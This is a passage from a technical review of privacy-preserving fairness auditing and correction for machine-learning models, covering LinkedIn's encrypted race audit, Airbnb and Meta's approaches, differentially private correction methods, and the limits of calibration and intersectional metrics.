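e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + 5) ≈ 94.7%

They combine these answers with the estimates and slightly reduce any probability above a threshold of 0.825. Otherwise, a record with a probability of 100% would obviously have come from somebody who answered the survey. The teams then take seven steps:

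1. Each team generates its own secret keys and keeps them only in its computer's memory.
2. The testers encrypt the member IDs and, with a different key, the race probabilities. They send both to the product team and delete the readable table.
3. The product team encrypts those IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and returns them.
4. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and test values, such as how well the model ranked the items a member saw, and sends them to the testers.
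5. The testers add their own layer of encryption to the product team's IDs. They match the rows of the two tables by the doubly encrypted IDs, then delete those IDs.
6. The testers decrypt the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and use them to weight and add up the encrypted test values.
7. The product team decrypts the totals for each group.

The matching in step 5 works because the two layers of encryption give the same result in either order, so a member who appears in both tables gets the same code in each. The encryption resembles raising a number to a secret power, where (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ.

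Step 6 uses a limited form of homomorphic encryption that can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, but can't divide them. The testers therefore calculate the numerator and denominator of each group's average separately and multiply both by the same random number. When the product team divides one by the other, the random number cancels out, so the team learns the average but not the original numerator or denominator.

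The testers never see a member's test values, and the product team never sees anyone's race probabilities. A tester who secretly kept a copy of the original table might match some rows by their exact probabilities, but would learn only that those members were in the test.

Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that an epsilon of 4.5 is weak protection by itself. Someone who considered all six categories equally likely and then saw an altered answer would be almost 95% sure of the true one. LinkedIn relies more on the encryption, deleting the data, and internal rules such as legal approval for each measurement.

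The separation is also weaker than in *Blind Justice*, because both teams work for the same company. It protects members from a curious employee or a data breach, but not from managers who decide to combine the data.

### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn reports results for two AI systems. The first ranks members as candidates. The testers had too few neighbouring pairs of candidates to compare all six categories, so they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else. They checked whether members of either group appeared above people who turned out to be more relevant, and found no significant sign of this in the top six positions.

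The second system recommends items to members, and the testers measured how well it ranked items for each of the six racial groups. LinkedIn rated the bias as low because the groups' confidence intervals all overlapped. But every group scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because the audit covered a different population, since it left out members outside the US and in some states with stricter privacy laws. By their own definition, the metric flags a group that scores too far below the overall average, so it could have flagged all six.

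Checking whether intervals overlap is also a lenient test. If one group scores 50% and another 53%, each with a margin of error of 2 points, the intervals overlap, but the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level if tested directly. LinkedIn's intervals don't account for errors in the race estimates, which can make a gap look smaller, as in the example with groups A and B. The results are therefore good evidence against a large disparity in either system, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

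The calculation seems reliable. On artificial data for 40,000 searches, the encrypted version of the candidate test came within 0.0003 of the correct answers. However, testing and debugging the system cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable single-party system.

It would also be hard to copy outside the United States. European countries have no shared set of ethnic categories and often lack the census data needed to estimate people's ethnicity. The six US categories that LinkedIn uses date from 1997, and federal agencies must add one for Middle Eastern and North African people by March 2029.

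### Airbnb and Meta

Airbnb and Meta also measure racial disparities without asking most users their race, but neither relies on encryption in the way LinkedIn does:

| | LinkedIn | Airbnb | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of race data | Surname, location and some self-reports | First name and profile photo | Surname and location |
| Main protection | Encrypted calculation, noise in self-reports | Grouping of similar records, outside partner | Noise in group totals |
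| Purpose | Auditing AI models | Finding gaps in bookings | Changing who sees certain adverts |

Airbnb started Project Lighthouse in 2020 with the racial justice organisation Color of Change. It measures the race that other people would perceive from a guest's name and photo, which suits an audit of hosts' decisions. According to Osoba and colleagues, an outside organisation estimates perceived race, and Airbnb protects the data with k-anonymity, which means changing records until each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others. For example, Airbnb could replace three guests' booking totals of 4, 5 and 6 with 5 for all of them. Each set of matching records must also include several racial groups, so that finding somebody's set does not reveal their race. Unlike differential privacy, this does not limit what somebody with outside information could learn. Airbnb had privacy and civil rights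 specialists review the method, including some from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (Airbnb, 2022).

The first results covered a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 (Fortune, 2022). Guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their requests and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%, according to Tobin's *Airbnb anti-discrimination study finds bias persists in bookings*. Requests from guests perceived as Black were therefore almost one and a half times as likely to fail (8.6% compared with 5.9%). Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) confirms that this was the widest gap between any two groups.

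Airbnb promises to use the information only to research and address discrimination, never to change an individual's experience, and lets users opt out. An audit with an opt-out probably misses far fewer people than a voluntary survey, but it also includes many who have never thought about whether to take part.

Meta's Variance Reduction System goes beyond an audit by using its measurements to change who sees an advert. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) links the system to a June 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. Advertisers on Meta's platforms can no longer target certain adverts by gender, age or postcode, but Meta acknowledges that people's interests and activity can still affect which groups see them. The system compares the people who have seen a housing, job or credit advert with everyone the advertiser was trying to reach, then adjusts delivery to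 make the two groups more alike.

Meta (2023) says the system has no access to any individual's age, gender or estimated race. It receives only group totals, to which Meta adds noise for differential privacy. LinkedIn adds no comparable noise to its final scores, so the noise it does add protects only the members who answered its survey.

The settlement also required an independent review. In a July 2023 addition to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta reported that the reviewer, Guidehouse, had confirmed its compliance. Guidehouse created synthetic data and used it to test Meta's calculations. Guidehouse says its later reviews also covered how Meta samples the people eligible to see an advert.

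These checks can show that Meta calculates the agreed metrics correctly, but not that the metrics are good. For example, Meta and the Department of Justice agreed to use a 50% probability threshold for the race estimates. Such thresholds can badly distort a gap, as with the hypothetical lender whose 40-point gap appeared to be 100 points. Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) is more critical than the compliance reports and describes structural deficiencies in Meta's efforts to reduce discrimination.

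### Would people share their data for an encrypted audit?

LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta estimate race largely because few people tell them their race. Encryption might make people more willing to disclose it. A survey by He and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested this with 833 job seekers in European countries. The researchers analysed 795 responses, about 40% of them from non-white participants, whom they oversampled.

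Participants first read an illustrated explanation of how an encrypted audit of hiring software works, and had to answer three questions about it correctly. In each of five tasks, they then chose between two versions of such an audit or rejected both. The versions differed in seven ways, including the payment, the protection of the data and the organisation that stored it. Afterwards, participants ranked the seven features by importance and rated each option. On the rating scale, 0 means least acceptable, 50 is neutral and 100 means most acceptable:

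| Option | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Anonymisation and encryption | 76 |
| The same, with the data split between parties | 86 |
| A research centre stores the data | 77 |
| A commercial company stores the data | 57 |
| Auditors or regulators run the audit | 74 |
| The developer of the hiring software runs it | 64 |
| No payment | 40 |
| $5 gift card | 80 |

Splitting the data raised acceptance by 10 points, but payment had the most influence in the choice tasks, at 24% of the total, compared with 15% for data protection. Yet when participants ranked the features directly, they put the protection of their data first and payment last. This suggests that what people say matters to them is a poor guide to what they will choose, although people who fill in surveys for money may care about payment more than most.

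Participants were also more willing to share when the audit collected more data. They gave a rating of 75 to an audit that used their qualifications and the hiring decisions as well as demographic data, compared with 67 for one that used demographic data alone. People saw the larger request as more useful for fairness, He and colleagues suggest. Non-white participants gave basic encryption a rating of 80, while white participants gave it 74. This is encouraging for audits, which need data from the groups most at risk of discrimination, but an organisation could also more easily persuade these groups to accept weak protection.

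The option to split the data came with a promise that no single party would have full access to it. But in the protocol He and colleagues describe, applicants give their answers to a trusted third party, which sees every answer before splitting it. In *Blind Justice*, applicants split their own data, which would keep the promise. The difference could also matter under Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, which does not let a provider give other parties access to the data. A provider could argue that a random-looking share gives nobody access, but it could not argue this if the third party receives the original answer.

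The survey measured attitudes and didn't require anyone to give their ethnicity to an employer's auditor. LinkedIn's experience suggests that far fewer people might do so in practice. About 94% of its US members have not reported their race, although LinkedIn asked them to fill in a voluntary survey, not to join an encrypted audit.

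## Can a model be corrected while the attributes stay concealed?

An audit can show that a model is biased, but it doesn't correct the model. Attribute-Conceal only answers fairness queries, and Hamman and colleagues leave private training and post-processing to future work. Other researchers have developed methods for both, but some require each new applicant's group as an input, so a lender barred from using race can't use them.

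### How post-processing sets the lottery

The lottery that Hardt and colleagues use to reach equalized odds is one of the easiest corrections to make private. In the example with 20 loan applicants, it changes decisions only in group 0. Let p₁ be the probability that the bank approves somebody the model approved, and p₀ the probability that it approves somebody the model refused. Group 0 starts with true and false positive rates of 75% and 25%, so to match group 1's 75% and 50%, the bank needs

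0.75p₁ + 0.25p₀ = 0.75 (people who would repay)

0.25p₁ + 0.75p₀ = 0.50 (people who would default)

The solution is p₁ = 0.875 and p₀ = 0.375, the lottery described earlier. In general, the bank finds these probabilities with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum (here, the expected errors) subject to limits on other weighted sums. The only inputs are the numbers of people in each combination of group, decision and true outcome, which for two groups means eight counts.

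### Adding noise to the error rates

In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) add noise to these counts. Developers first train a model without the protected attribute. Someone who holds the attributes, such as a regulator or compliance team, then adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε to each count and solves the linear program with the noisy counts. The numerator is 2 because moving one person to the other group lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1.

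With 20 applicants and an epsilon of 1, the noise would swamp counts that run from 1 to 6. With 2,000 applicants in the same proportions, it might change them like this:

| | Group 1, true | Group 1, noisy | Group 0, true | Group 0, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 600 | 598 | 300 | 302 |
| Would repay, refused | 200 | 201 | 100 | 99 |
| Would default, approved | 200 | 199 | 100 | 103 |
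| Would default, refused | 200 | 203 | 300 | 299 |

If the bank equalises the noisy rates exactly, it gets p₁ = 0.874 and p₀ = 0.364. The real false positive rate is then 49.2% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to less than one. The true positive rates differ by 0.3 points.

The actual algorithm allows a slightly larger gap to account for the noise. For 2,000 applicants and an epsilon of 1, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that no gap exceeds 10.7 points and that the error rate is at most 12.2 points higher than with the ordinary lottery. With 20,000 applicants, these limits fall to 1.0 and 1.2 points. These are worst cases, and typical results should be much better.

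Like the ordinary lottery, this one can't be run without knowing every new applicant's group. A regulator that holds the data on race could help a bank correct its model once, but Jagielski and colleagues doubt that the regulator could take part in every later decision through an encrypted protocol.

The lottery can also reveal which group an applicant belongs to. In the example, it never changes a decision in group 1, so anyone who sees both the model's answer and the bank's final decision can tell that an applicant whose result changed is in group 0. A quarter of group 0 would be exposed this way. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it protects the people whose records were used to set the lottery, not the people who apply later.

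### Private training without the attribute at decision time

A lender that cannot use race in its decisions needs a correction built into the model. Encrypted training, as in *Blind Justice*, can build in that correction without showing the lender anyone's race, but the finished model may still reveal some people's race. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, which stores some of its training records as part of its decision rule. If race is one of the features, anyone who receives the model can read the race of the people in those records, even if the training was encrypted.

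Their second algorithm is a differentially private form of in-processing. The program trains a model on the permitted features, measures the gaps in error rates between groups, adds noise to those measurements, and raises the penalty on any gap that is too large. It then trains another model with the new penalties, and this training is also partly random. After many rounds, the program combines the models into one rule that picks one of them at random for each applicant.

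The bank never needs to know a new applicant's group. However, two applicants with identical features have the same probability of approval but may get different decisions by chance, which weakens one of the main arguments for train-only use.

In-processing needs much more data than post-processing. With post-processing, the extra error caused by privacy shrinks in proportion to the number of people, so a bank needs about twice as many records to halve it. With in-processing, the error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the bank needs about four times as many. Tighter fairness is also harder to achieve. Without privacy, developers can allow larger penalties and run the program for longer, but with privacy every extra round uses up some of the privacy budget.

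Jagielski and colleagues compared the two methods on about 2,000 records of American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. Post-processing balanced accuracy and fairness well at meaningful values of epsilon, but in-processing did not. They calculate that in-processing would get the same results with a meaningful epsilon if the dataset were ten times as large. With enough data, in-processing should do better than post-processing, because it can approach the best possible fair model, while post-processing is limited by the model it starts from.

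Part of the loss from concealment comes from deciding without the attribute, whatever the algorithm. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, with 2,500 future defaulters in each group, and can either refuse everyone, approve only the applicants in one postcode, or choose between these two rules at random. The gap in false positive rates may not exceed 1 point. The postcode rule has a gap of 1 point, so the bank can use it every time. If one approved defaulter turns out to belong to the other group, the gap can rise to about 1.04 points, and the bank can then use the rule only 1/1.04 ≈ 96% of the time. One person's race has lowered the chance of approval for everybody in the postcode by about 4 points, and hiding that takes a lot of noise. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the effect is far smaller if the bank can also use rules based on group, because these can offset a small gap directly.

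Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, made private in-processing practical for larger models. Developers usually train such models on small batches of records, but earlier private methods either had to process the whole dataset at every step or had no guarantee of settling on a solution. Their method adds a penalty based on

D = Σ P(ŷ, a)² / (P(ŷ) × P(a)) − 1

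where the sum covers every combination of decision ŷ and group a. D is zero only if the groups have the same approval rate. For the 20 applicants, it is about 0.028. A variant enforces equalized odds.

The program adds noise only to the part of each training step that comes from the penalty, since the rest doesn't involve protected attributes. The amount of noise depends on the size of the smallest group, doubling if that group makes up 5% of the data instead of 20%. In tests, the method balanced fairness and accuracy better than earlier private methods at every level of privacy. The finished model uses only permitted features.

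Developers could also avoid private training algorithms by using artificial records, which a program generates to resemble the real ones under differential privacy. *Where to Intervene?* compared corrections on such data and found that post-processing still reduced gaps reliably, while pre-processing and in-processing did so less reliably. It recommends an equalized-odds adjustment and a correction that changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Both normally require each new applicant's group, so US lenders again cannot use the methods that work best under privacy noise.

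### Private corrections for scores and categories

Some models predict an amount instead of a yes or no. Suppose a bank's model predicts credit limits of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 for three people in group A, and $1,000, $3,000 and $5,000 for three people in group B. To give both groups the same set of limits with the smallest changes, the bank can average the limits of people with the same rank in their group. Each group then gets $1,500, $3,500 and $5,500.

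*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a private way to adjust a model's predictions so that groups' results are more equal. The program sorts the predictions into bins, counts the people from each group in each bin, adds noise to the counts and calculates the adjustments from the noisy counts. With more bins, each count is smaller and the noise distorts it more. For 1,000 people in two groups, ten bins give an average count of 50, while the noise at an epsilon of 1 has a scale of 2. With 250 bins, the average count is also 2, so the noise is as large as the count. Using fewer bins makes the groups' results more equal but the predictions less precise.

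*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) develops a similar correction for classification models with two or more categories. The correction protects each person's whole record, not just the protected attribute. The unfairness added by the privacy protection provably shrinks as the number of people N grows, roughly in proportion to log(N)/√N.

On the Adult census records, with epsilons of 0.5 and 1, Say and colleagues' method made fewer errors than earlier private methods at similar or smaller gaps between men and women. Some of its lead may come from using gender to make predictions, which the earlier method by Lowy and colleagues does not do. Say and colleagues call private correction without the attribute at decision time an important and challenging open problem for their approach.

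Both methods enforce statistical parity, so a bank can set the correction using data from applicants it refused. A correction for equalized odds cannot use that data, because the bank never learned whether those applicants would have repaid.

None of these private methods can guarantee perfect fairness, except by producing a useless model, such as one that refuses everyone. As Xian and colleagues explain, a model that is exactly fair for one dataset may be slightly unfair if a single person's group changes. Differential privacy requires the program to be almost as likely to produce that model from the changed dataset, so it will sometimes produce a model that is not exactly fair.

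### Correcting a model when nobody holds the true attributes

In all the methods so far, whoever corrects the model sees everyone's true attribute, unless they also use encryption. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, avoid this by having people randomise their own answers before anyone collects them. The randomisation works like the altered labels described earlier, so with two groups and an epsilon of 1, about 73% of the reports are true.

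Developers first train a model on half of the data with a fairness constraint, treating the reported groups as if they were the true ones. A model that uses only permitted features and is exactly fair to the reported groups is also exactly fair to the true groups. But a real model is only approximately fair, and the random answers make the gaps between groups look smaller than they are. The developers therefore use the other half of the data to estimate the true error rates, then correct the model by randomizing its decisions with probabilities that depend on each applicant's reported group.

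The lottery has to allow for wrong reports. If the bank in the example applied its original lottery to the reported groups, the false positive rates would be 53% in group 1 and 43% in group 0, so a gap of 10 points would remain. To close it, the bank has to treat the reported groups more differently:

| | Reports group 1 | Reports group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model approved | 100% approved | 79% approved |
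| Model refused | 0% approved | 63% approved |

The true positive rate is then 75% and the false positive rate 56% in both true groups. Expected errors are about 7.5 in 20, compared with 7 if the bank knows everybody's group and 6 with no correction. This assumes the bank has estimated all the rates exactly, which would take a lot of data.

On the Adult records, the full method produced smaller gaps than the first step alone at every privacy level Mozannar and colleagues tried, but it was less accurate. It partly hides the true attribute even from the bank, but it requires every new applicant to report a group. A law against using race in decisions would probably cover a noisy report of race too, since the bank would treat people differently based on that report.

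Mozannar and colleagues also consider what happens when people can decline to answer. Developers can still measure a gap in error rates correctly if the decision to answer depends only on group and true outcome, so it doesn't matter if women answer less often than men. But if, among women who would repay a loan, those with high incomes answer more often than the rest, the measured gap may be wrong.

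Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, change how the answers are randomised. They choose the probabilities of a false report so that the reported groups differ as little as possible in their outcomes, and then train a model on the altered data. At an epsilon of 1 and the same accuracy, their method left a statistical parity gap of 11.0 points on Adult, compared with 11.5 for a leading post-processing method, and 24.3 compared with 26.8 on the COMPAS records. The improvement is small and the remaining gaps are large, but the post-processing method had no privacy protection.

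*FedPF* (2025) alters protected attributes in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. The same difficulty arises, because the noise that protects people also makes unfairness harder to detect and correct.

### Post-processing that does not ask for the attribute

Ţifrea and colleagues correct a model by adding a term, T, to its score. T is based on permitted features, and training it requires the original model's scores but not its inner workings. A compliance team could therefore train T and give developers the corrected model without showing them anyone's protected attribute. The method needs group labels for only some of the people, and it can do much better than retraining the whole model when labels are scarce.

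But this separation is organisational, and the method does not limit what T reveals about the people whose data trained it. The compliance team could probably fix this by training T with the noisy steps that Lowy and colleagues use, because T can be trained with almost any fairness penalty. Somebody would have to test how much this reduces accuracy.

Some other post-processing methods guess the attribute instead of asking for it. OxonFair, a toolkit described in *BiMi Sheets* (2025), sets a separate threshold for each group and uses inferred groups when it doesn't have the real ones. A bank that guesses race this way doesn't have to ask applicants for it, but nothing is concealed from the bank. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) corrects predictions without the attribute, but the researchers had to guess people's groups to run the older methods they compared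 it with. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) corrects the predictions of commercial language models whose inner workings are secret. It doesn't need the attribute at decision time either, but it needs examples labelled with race to set the correction.

*CAFP* (2026) proposes training a model that uses the protected attribute, running it on each person twice, once with the attribute switched, and averaging the two predictions. With two groups, the average is the same whichever group the person belongs to, so the bank doesn't need to know the person's group.

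In the earlier example with postcodes and savings, averaging the two groups' estimates gives 55% for savers (from 70% and 40%) and 35% for everyone else (from 50% and 20%). With a 50% cut-off, the bank approves all the savers, who make up half of each group. Including the group in training stops the model from using postcode as a proxy for it, and averaging then removes the effect of the group itself. But the approval rates are equal only because savings are equally common in both groups. If more of group A had savings, a gap in approval rates would remain. With this method, developers also see everyone's group during training.

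### Methods that use no protected attributes

The surest way to conceal an attribute is not to collect it. Some methods try to reduce bias without it, usually by training more heavily on data from people for whom the model works badly. Adversarially reweighted learning gives more weight to the kinds of records on which the model makes many errors. Learning from failure trains one network to be as biased as possible, then trains a second mainly on the examples the first gets wrong.

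Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, use other labels in place of protected attributes. Suppose developers want a network to recognise neckties in photographs. They train an ordinary network, then compare its accuracy on people with and without each of the other labelled features, excluding protected ones. They choose the feature with the largest difference in accuracy, and can add a second that is statistically independent of the first. They then train the network to clearly separate every combination of necktie and chosen features.

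The researchers tested this on two collections of face photographs, using gender only to check the results. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points:

| Label | Ordinary training | Two other features | Same method using gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a necktie | 18.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Sideburns | 12.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Big nose | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Beard stubble | 27.1 | 22.9 | 22.8 |

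The method often does nearly as well as the version that is given people's gender, and overall accuracy rises in all four cases. On one of the collections, its average gender gap across all labels was 7.4 points, compared with 9.4 for adversarially reweighted learning. The comparison with learning from failure is less informative because learning from failure seems to have had no effect. Its results are identical to those of ordinary training for all three labels reported in detail from the larger collection.

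These results depend on how Majumdar and colleagues measure fairness. They introduce a new metric, but its formula simplifies to the difference in error rates between groups. Other metrics can give the opposite result. When they trained an ordinary network to recognise a fringe, it classified all 6,880 test photographs as having none. Its equal opportunity gap was zero because it missed every man and every woman who had a fringe. The new method identified 67% of the men with a fringe and 80% of the women with one, which is far more useful but creates a gap of 13 percentage points.

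The method also relies on proxies. For sideburns, the first feature it chose had a correlation with gender of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the network was using something close to gender. Such a feature is easy to find in the face collections because each photograph has 40 labels. A bank's data may not contain one, and without data on gender or race the bank could not tell whether the method had worked.

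### Comparing the methods

In the table, "hidden from" refers to the people whose records developers use to train or correct the model. When the attribute is hidden from the model's users, whoever trains or corrects the model still sees the true values unless they add encryption.

| Method | Attribute needed at training or correction | Needed at decision time | Hidden from | Metric enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
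| Hardt and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Equalized odds or equal opportunity |
| Jagielski and colleagues, post-processing | Yes | Yes | Users of the model | Equalized odds |
| Jagielski and colleagues, in-processing | Yes | No | Users of the model | Equalized odds |
| Lowy and colleagues | Yes | No | Users of the model | Statistical parity or equalized odds |
| Xian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Users of the model | Statistical parity for amounts |
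| Say and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Users of the model | Statistical parity |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Randomised answer only | Randomised answer | Everyone, including developers, but only partly | Equalized odds |
| Ţifrea and colleagues | Yes | No | Nobody, unless a separate team trains the correction | Statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds |
| *CAFP* | Yes | No, with two groups | Nobody | None directly |
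| Majumdar and colleagues | No, only for testing | No | Everyone, if nobody collects it for testing | Equal accuracy |

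## Which fairness metrics do concealing methods leave out?

Most of the correction methods compared above enforce statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, and systems for concealed audits support a similarly short list of metrics. Calibration and fairness across intersecting groups are largely missing because both require dividing people into small groups, where noise distorts results the most. Individual fairness is missing because it depends on a measure of similarity between people, and counterfactual fairness because it depends on a causal model, neither of which encryption or noise can supply.

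### What Attribute-Conceal proves

Hamman and colleagues say their techniques extend to equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and the absolute values of these metrics. But they prove their two smooth-sensitivity theorems only for the statistical parity gap, with one protected attribute that has two groups.

An appendix adds a version for the absolute value of the gap, but it relies on a bound that is slightly too low. According to the proof, changing one person's attribute moves the absolute gap by at most 1/2. Suppose the larger group has four people, two of them approved, and the smaller group has two, one of them approved. If the refused member of the smaller group belonged to the larger group instead, the approval rates would be 2/5 and 1/1, and the absolute gap would rise from 0 to 0.6. The mistake matters less as the groups grow. A compliance team can avoid it by adding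 the noise required for the ordinary gap, which is always enough.

For equal opportunity, Hamman and colleagues state a bound only for the plain Laplace mechanism. They refer readers to an appendix for the proof, but it covers only statistical parity. The bound is also slightly too low, because it uses the number of people in the whole test set, while the metric counts only those whose true label is favourable. Of the 20 loan applicants in the earlier example, 12 would repay, so one changed attribute can move the equal opportunity gap by up to 1/2 + 1/11 ≈ 0.59, not the 1/2 + 1/19 ≈ 0.55 that comes from counting all 20.

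The smooth-sensitivity proof also applies to equal opportunity if the team counts only the people who would repay, but the smaller groups add noise. In the earlier example with groups of 100 and 900, one query and an epsilon of 1, the noise scale for statistical parity was 7 percentage points. If half of each group would repay, the scale for equal opportunity is 13 points. Equalized odds needs a second score, for the people who would default. This uses no extra privacy budget, because each person counts towards only one of the two scores.

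Predictive parity is harder because it is calculated only from the people a model approves. If a strict model approves 5 people from the smaller group and 95 from the other, the noise scale is about 186 points, which makes the score useless.

### What *Blind Justice* and LinkedIn cover

Kilbertus and colleagues define six group metrics but build their system around one, a minimum ratio between the groups' approval rates. With two groups, this works like the impact ratio in New York City's hiring law. They believe a similar approach could equalise accuracy, true positive rates and true negative rates, which would cover equal opportunity and equalized odds. They do not expect this for predictive values, because in 2018 they knew of no efficient way to train for those even without encryption. An encrypted audit of a finished model would be easier, since checking predictive parity requires only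 a few counts.

LinkedIn has deployed three metrics, although the two audits it reports use only its ranking metrics. The third, Equal Revocation of Opportunity, is meant to compare false positive rates, but Osoba and colleagues divide the number of false positives by the number of people in the group, instead of by the number whose true label is unfavourable. For the 20 applicants, this gives 2/12 ≈ 17% in group 1 and 1/8 ≈ 13% in group 0, a gap of 4 percentage points instead of the 25 given by the usual false positive rates. A company that wants to check equalized odds would need to change the denominator.

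### Calibration

A model is calibrated for a group if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

for every score s that it gives to members of group a. Calibration over the whole population is a weak requirement. As *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out, a model that predicts the average for everybody satisfies it perfectly. Since 12 of the 20 applicants would repay, a bank could give each of them a score of 60%. But 67% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 would repay, so the model is not calibrated for either group.

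Real models give many different scores, so auditors usually sort people into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's average score with its repayment rate. Suppose the smaller group has 100 members, spread evenly across the bins, and half of each bin would repay. For every bin, the compliance team publishes noisy counts of the members who would repay and of those who would default. Each person affects only one count, so noise with a scale of 1/ε is enough however many bins there are. With an epsilon of 1, the standard errors in a bin's repayment rate are roughly:

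| Bins | Members per bin | Sampling error (points) | Error from privacy noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 10 |

With ten times as many bins, the sampling error is about three times as large, but the error from privacy noise is ten times as large. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) finds the same pattern. It also finds that, with a well-chosen number of bins and no privacy noise, halving the error takes about 8 times as many people. If noise protects only the bin totals, this is still roughly true for large datasets. If people randomise their own records, it takes 16 times as many.

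Summary statistics can magnify the noise. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard check of calibration, adds up

(O − E)² / E

over all the bins and both outcomes, where O is the observed number of people and E the number the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts 2 repayers in the lowest bin and there are 4. This adds (4 − 2)²/2 = 2 to the total. If privacy noise changes the prediction to 0.5, it adds 24.5. With ten bins, a model normally fails the test at about 15.5, so noise in one bin would be enough to fail it. *Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2025) found large variation between runs of a private version of this test on a bank's data, and attributed it to bins with few positive cases.

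LinkedIn has designed a calibration test but not deployed it. Instead of using bins, the test estimates the average outcome near a few reference scores:

m̂ⱼ(s) = Σ pᵢⱼ K(Sᵢ − s) Yᵢ / Σ pᵢⱼ K(Sᵢ − s)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i belongs to group j, and K gives more weight to people whose scores are close to s. The test adds up the weighted differences between two groups across the reference scores, so positive and negative differences can cancel out. For example, if women's repayment rate is 10 percentage points higher than men's at a low score and 10 points lower at a high score, the total is zero when the two scores have equal weight.

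### Calibration for many groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Checking for it can reveal, for example, that a medical model that is well calibrated overall is poorly calibrated for patients with a particular history. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that with a fixed number of groups, halving the error takes about four times as much data, as it does for ordinary calibration. If the number of groups increases as the permitted error gets smaller, halving the error takes about eight times as much.

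*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating how far an existing model is from multicalibration can take more computation than training a multicalibrated model. A compliance team with six racial groups can avoid this problem by checking them one at a time, but the extra computation could matter if the team wanted to search thousands of combinations.

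Differential privacy can also reduce the amount of data that multicalibration algorithms need. These algorithms repeatedly look for the group with the worst error and correct the model for it, which can lead them to fit quirks of the data. Privacy noise can limit this. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that existing results of this kind have loose bounds and little testing. Its own method for learning across many groups has to list every group, which is impossible for very large collections of groups. These methods use noise mainly to reduce the data they need, so someone would still have to test whether they protect people's attributes at a useful epsilon.

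### Intersecting groups

Suppose equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women apply to a bank. It approves 70% of White men and Black women, but only 30% of White women and Black men. Each race and each sex then has an approval rate of 50%, so an audit by race or sex alone will find no gap. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) calls for measures that compare groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women.

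These groups quickly become small as attributes are added. Three attributes with two values each produce 8 intersections, and ten produce 1,024. With ten, a test set of 1,000 people would average fewer than one person per intersection.

The next table compares a group of 500, 50 or 5 people with everyone else in a test set of 1,000, using one query and an epsilon of 1. All figures are in percentage points, and half of each group is approved where this matters:

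| Group size | Largest effect of one person on the gap | Noise scale, Attribute-Conceal | Typical error, noisy counts | Sampling error in the group's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 13 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 182 | About 35 | 22 |

Either method is accurate enough for most audits of a group of 500 people. In a group of 50, the noise from Attribute-Conceal would hide all but large gaps, while noisy counts add less error than sampling does. Nobody can measure a gap reliably in a group of 5, even without privacy protection, so encryption cannot help. Publishing an exact score for such a group is also risky because one person can move it by 20 points.

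A team can audit more groups without using up the privacy budget if every person belongs to exactly one intersection. Changing somebody's attributes then moves them from one group to another, so only those two groups' comparisons with everyone else change. The team can therefore give each comparison half of the budget, however many groups there are. For the group of 50, the noise scale would rise from 13 points to 25. This does not work for overlapping groups such as women, Black people and Black women, because one change can affect more than two comparisons.

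Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a measure that gives small groups less weight, as *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains:

P(G) × |m(G) − m| < limit

P(G) is the group's share of the population, m(G) is its approval rate and m is the overall rate. The weighted gap is much easier to measure privately because one person can change it by at most 1/n, where n is the size of the whole test set, regardless of the group's size. But a bank can treat a small group very badly without exceeding the limit. If it approves half of its 1,000 applicants but none of a group of 5, the weighted gap is 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is below a limit of 0.01.

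Differential fairness, which *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) introduced, gives every group equal weight. For each decision y and every pair of groups i and j, it requires

e^(−d) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | group i) / P(Ŷ = y | group j) ≤ e^d

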